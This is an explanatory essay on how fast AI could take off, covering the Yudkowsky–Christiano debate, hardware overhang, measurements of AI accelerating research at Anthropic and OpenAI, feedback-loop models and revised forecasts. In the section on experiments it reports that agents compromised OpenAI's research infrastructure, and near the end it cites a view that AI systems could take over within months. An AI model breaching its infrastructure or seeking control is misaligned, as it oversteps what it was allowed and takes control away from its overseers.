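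Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Hardware overhang

A new algorithm could have a larger immediate effect if it arrived late, when developers already owned many chips. Researchers call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. Suppose an algorithm can do one researcher's work on 100 chips, and a company starts with 1,000 chips and doubles its stock every seven months. If the algorithm arrived at the start, the company could use it to do the work of 10 researchers. If it arrived 35 months later, the company would have 32,000 chips, enough to do the work of 320.

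| When the company finds the algorithm | Chips it owns | AI researchers it can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10 |
| After 3.5 years | 64,000 | 640 |
| After 7 years | 4.1 million | 41,000 |

If the company finds the algorithm at the start, its AI workforce grows from 10 to 41,000 over seven years, so people have time to notice. If it finds the algorithm after seven years, all 41,000 AI workers can start as soon as the system is trained. The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Yudkowsky imagines a developer using 100 times as many GPUs to build a mind 100 times as large, with some thoughts running 10,000 times as fast as a person's. Language models in 2026 are far slower than that, so most of the gain would probably come from extra copies or larger models.

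The example leaves out that, by the seventh year, the company would already be using its chips to run the best methods it had. If an older algorithm could do a researcher's work on 150 chips, the company would already have 27,000 AI researchers, and the new algorithm would increase their number only 1.5-fold. If the older algorithm needed 10,000 chips, the increase would be 100-fold. The size of the jump therefore depends on how much better the new algorithm is than the old one. Spare chips make a missing insight more dangerous without making it more likely that one is missing.

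An overhang could grow if algorithms stopped improving while factories kept making chips. If the stock of chips kept growing at the same rate, it would increase about 35-fold during a three-year delay. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if advanced AI arrives soon rather than late, and the build-up of chips is one reason to think so. But companies buy chips largely because their models keep improving, so they would probably buy fewer if progress stalled, unless it stalled because of a law that restricted AI research but not chip production.

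Even Christiano considers a very fast takeoff likely if people at first refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to. AI's ability to do the research could build up unused, and progress would jump once people started using it.

### Predictions and results to December 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky's confident predictions are about what happens after AI crosses the threshold, so years of smooth progress before then are only weak evidence against them. Still, a few of their statements were specific enough to compare with events.

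| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Less than 8% | More than 16% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| How long will AI be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it? | Long enough for a gradual speed-up | Perhaps a month, or an hour | Well over a month so far |
| Will the world economy grow 10% in a year before a takeoff ends? | Very likely | Hard to see how | Not yet |
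| How will income from OpenAI's coding tool Codex grow? | Steadily, doubling each year after a quick start | No firm forecast | A test of Christiano only |

The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky. His forecast gave it about twice the probability that the other forecast did, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky about twice as much weight as the other. But the forecasts were about how soon AI would win gold, and a smooth but rapid trend could also have produced the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* places the result on a regular progression, from problems that take top humans 0.1 minutes to problems that take 1, 10 and then 100 minutes.

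The evidence in the second row supports Christiano's view. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and have been useful but unreliable research assistants for much longer than a month. Yudkowsky could reply that AI has not yet reached the decisive threshold.

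Measured capabilities have mostly followed trends whose slope changes over time. Reasoning models and Anthropic's first Mythos model both appear to fit Grace's pattern, in which a jump comes with a new growth rate. Both jumps were large enough to throw off a forecast based on the earlier trend, but far smaller than a leap from useless to superhuman.

Both sides can cite some of the same evidence. GPT-3's ability to predict text roughly continued the existing trend, which fits Christiano's view, but almost nobody foresaw which new tasks it would be able to do, which fits Yudkowsky's. The same thing happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models began solving famous problems in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from their falling pretraining loss. Christiano responds that Yudkowsky should name a measure that matters more, such as jobs done or money earned, and that it will turn out to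 change gradually too.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have not agreed on rules for settling such cases. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had counted a different result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano.

So far, the economy has been closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Christiano predicted that weaker AI would transform the world before extremely powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual trend while laboratory prototypes became much more powerful. Despite recent advances in AI, world output is still on that trend.

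## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI helps with their own research. Most of these figures measure activity, such as how much code people write, but takeoff speed depends on how fast models become more capable. Code contributes to this indirectly, by helping researchers complete tasks so that they can run more experiments and use what they discover to build a better model.

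A large gain at one step of AI research can shrink at later steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets a team write eight times as much code as before. Half of the code goes into tools that nobody would have bothered to build before, so the team can prepare only four times as many experiments as before, and it has enough chips to run only twice as many as before. The extra experiments test ideas that the team had ranked lower, so it makes only 50% more discoveries. Some of these overlap, and its models improve only 30% faster. Gains can also grow from one step to the next, for example if AI chooses better experiments than people would.

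### Code and completed tasks

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic approved for its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines are in files that other software generates. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

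Anthropic has also reported that the share of the work AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure independence rather than results, since the work AI can do alone may be work people found easy.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them complete only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1, a researcher with eight times the code and the same amount of other work is about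 2.8 times as productive.

Others at METR disagree. A commenter objects that people may be testing more ideas in code because it takes little effort, while finding good ones about as often as before.

Researchers' own estimates of the gain are higher. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey and found its results to be weak evidence about risk because of the sample size, the wording and people's poor record at answering such questions accurately. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

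OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. This measure counts running time equally whether or not the agent succeeds.

OpenAI therefore also estimates how often agents succeed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of researchers' sessions. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But over roughly the same period, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

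Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these success rates do not apply to research as a whole. In January, they used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they used agents more for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

Even a completed task may not be useful. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote changes to real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

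### Experiments and the choice of what to try

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown significantly, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the increase. Faster coding cannot remove every delay, either. For example, after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security.

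AI is very good at experiments with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and do not mean that real training runs are 52 times as fast.

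In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

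Anthropic also tested how well models judge what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models can therefore often correct a researcher's mistakes, but a company that always followed their advice would also discard many good decisions.

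### Published output and discoveries

Software developers outside the AI companies are also producing much more code. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. Developers saved about a billion changes there in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for 14 billion in a year.

Counting these changes measures activity, and many of them may never become part of finished software. Someone also has to check them, and at Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

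*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed academic papers from a large online archive and found that the number per year had grown fastest in AI. But papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because papers had more co-authors.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked directly for changes in the rate of discovery, using all the public data its researchers could find.

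| Type of discovery | Change in the rate by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematical results | Some acceleration, though hard to measure objectively |
| Optimisations, such as faster algorithms | No dramatic acceleration |

Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, so this is evidence against a large speed-up in finding better algorithms. But METR could count only public discoveries, and companies have good reasons to keep such discoveries secret. The check is already out of date for mathematics, because it came before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September.

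### Capability gained at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on capability comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data for an assessment. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from that assessment.

METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

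The estimate depends on the method used to analyse the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

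METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Readers cannot check this claim because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence. METR also thinks causes other than AI contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

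The three main figures from Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to capability.

| Measure at Anthropic | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | Spring 2026 with 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output | March 2026, with and without AI | 4 times |
| Growth of the capability index | After October 2025 with before | 1.9 times |

The rows cover different periods, so the ratios between them are only rough. Still, the table is a reason not to treat an eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in progress.

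Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speedup as a threshold, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has probably passed the twofold threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

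### The strength of the feedback loop

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this in September 2026 by breaking the feedback loop into parts.

They describe each part by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. To find the strength of the whole loop, they multiply the elasticities, so one weak part weakens everything. With their central figure for the effect of algorithms on capability, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if:

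r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, and g is how much research effort rises for each point on Epoch AI's index. The number 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into index points. It is based on past data, in which each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, and on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. The condition then holds if g is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive for the condition to hold.

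To estimate the real value of g, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as they reported, the gain per point was:

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the 15% threshold. To reach it, those 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

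The real gain was probably smaller than 9%. If staff had become only twice as productive, it would be about 4% per point. Research also needs chips for experiments, so even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise total research effort by less than fourfold.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by 3.1, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have raised productivity by 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that g has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

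The threshold also depends on r, and estimates of r vary widely.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.96 (Ho and Whitfill, using OpenAI's staff and compute) | 16% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 13% |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill, using published papers) | 8% |

With r at 1.9, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to cross the threshold, so the calibration cannot rule out that AI progress has already crossed it. Two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

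Companies could narrow the range considerably. None publishes the share of its research budget spent on running AI, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving that fast, r is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They suggest a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others, which would measure g without relying on people's impressions.

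### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and the capabilities that the wider economy pays for "broad". AI could keep getting better at making training code run faster while making little progress at work whose quality is hard to check. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but most businesses would notice little change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

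The acceleration may also be brief if AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can't make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

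But progress on a narrow task can also help with other tasks. An AI system trying only to raise a benchmark score might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

METR's estimate for Anthropic mostly covers well-specified tasks, so the doubling could be largely limited to those tasks. A model that became much better at optimising code would score higher on benchmarks of this kind, even if it still judged research proposals as poorly as the models in TASTE.

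### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

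Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had barely changed as of August. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

METR's assessment was the most important reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One can get the same figure by starting at 1 and adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

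They stress that to make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI has to make each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. If labour and compute contribute equally to research effort and σ is 1, AI has to multiply labour by about 2.9 to multiply research effort by 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

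| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |

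The last method gives a later date when limited to runs that also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the others.

Others have also changed their minds, though many remain sceptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who made the case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

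The forecast could be wrong because of an error in its starting point. The table shows the speed-up due to AI under different METR estimates of the total acceleration and different shares of it attributed to AI.

| Total acceleration | If AI explains half | If AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.5 |

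The 80% share is hard to reconcile with a steady acceleration. If progress has been 1.9 times as fast ever since October 2025, and other causes were important at first, those causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, but a late expansion of reasoning training or a single jump with the first Mythos model would also fit the public data.

The methods are also not independent. Several use METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about its own staff, so an error in those sources would affect more than one row of the table. Agreement among the dates is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

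The February 2027 date also relies on a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a poor prediction, because it uses only the matching runs. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusions. In the median matching run, AI's research judgement had already caught up with that of a median researcher by September 2026. TasteVal offers some support for this where experiments have a clear score, but TASTE does not.

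Bottlenecks could also appear as AI takes over more of the work. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but a shortage of chips for experiments or of good human decisions might not show up until everything else is much faster.

The forecast could also be too cautious, because most of the simple methods extend recent trends without allowing for further speed-up as AI improves. If AI's contribution is growing as quickly as Lifland and colleagues believe, Anthropic's index should be rising noticeably faster than 29 points a year by early 2027.
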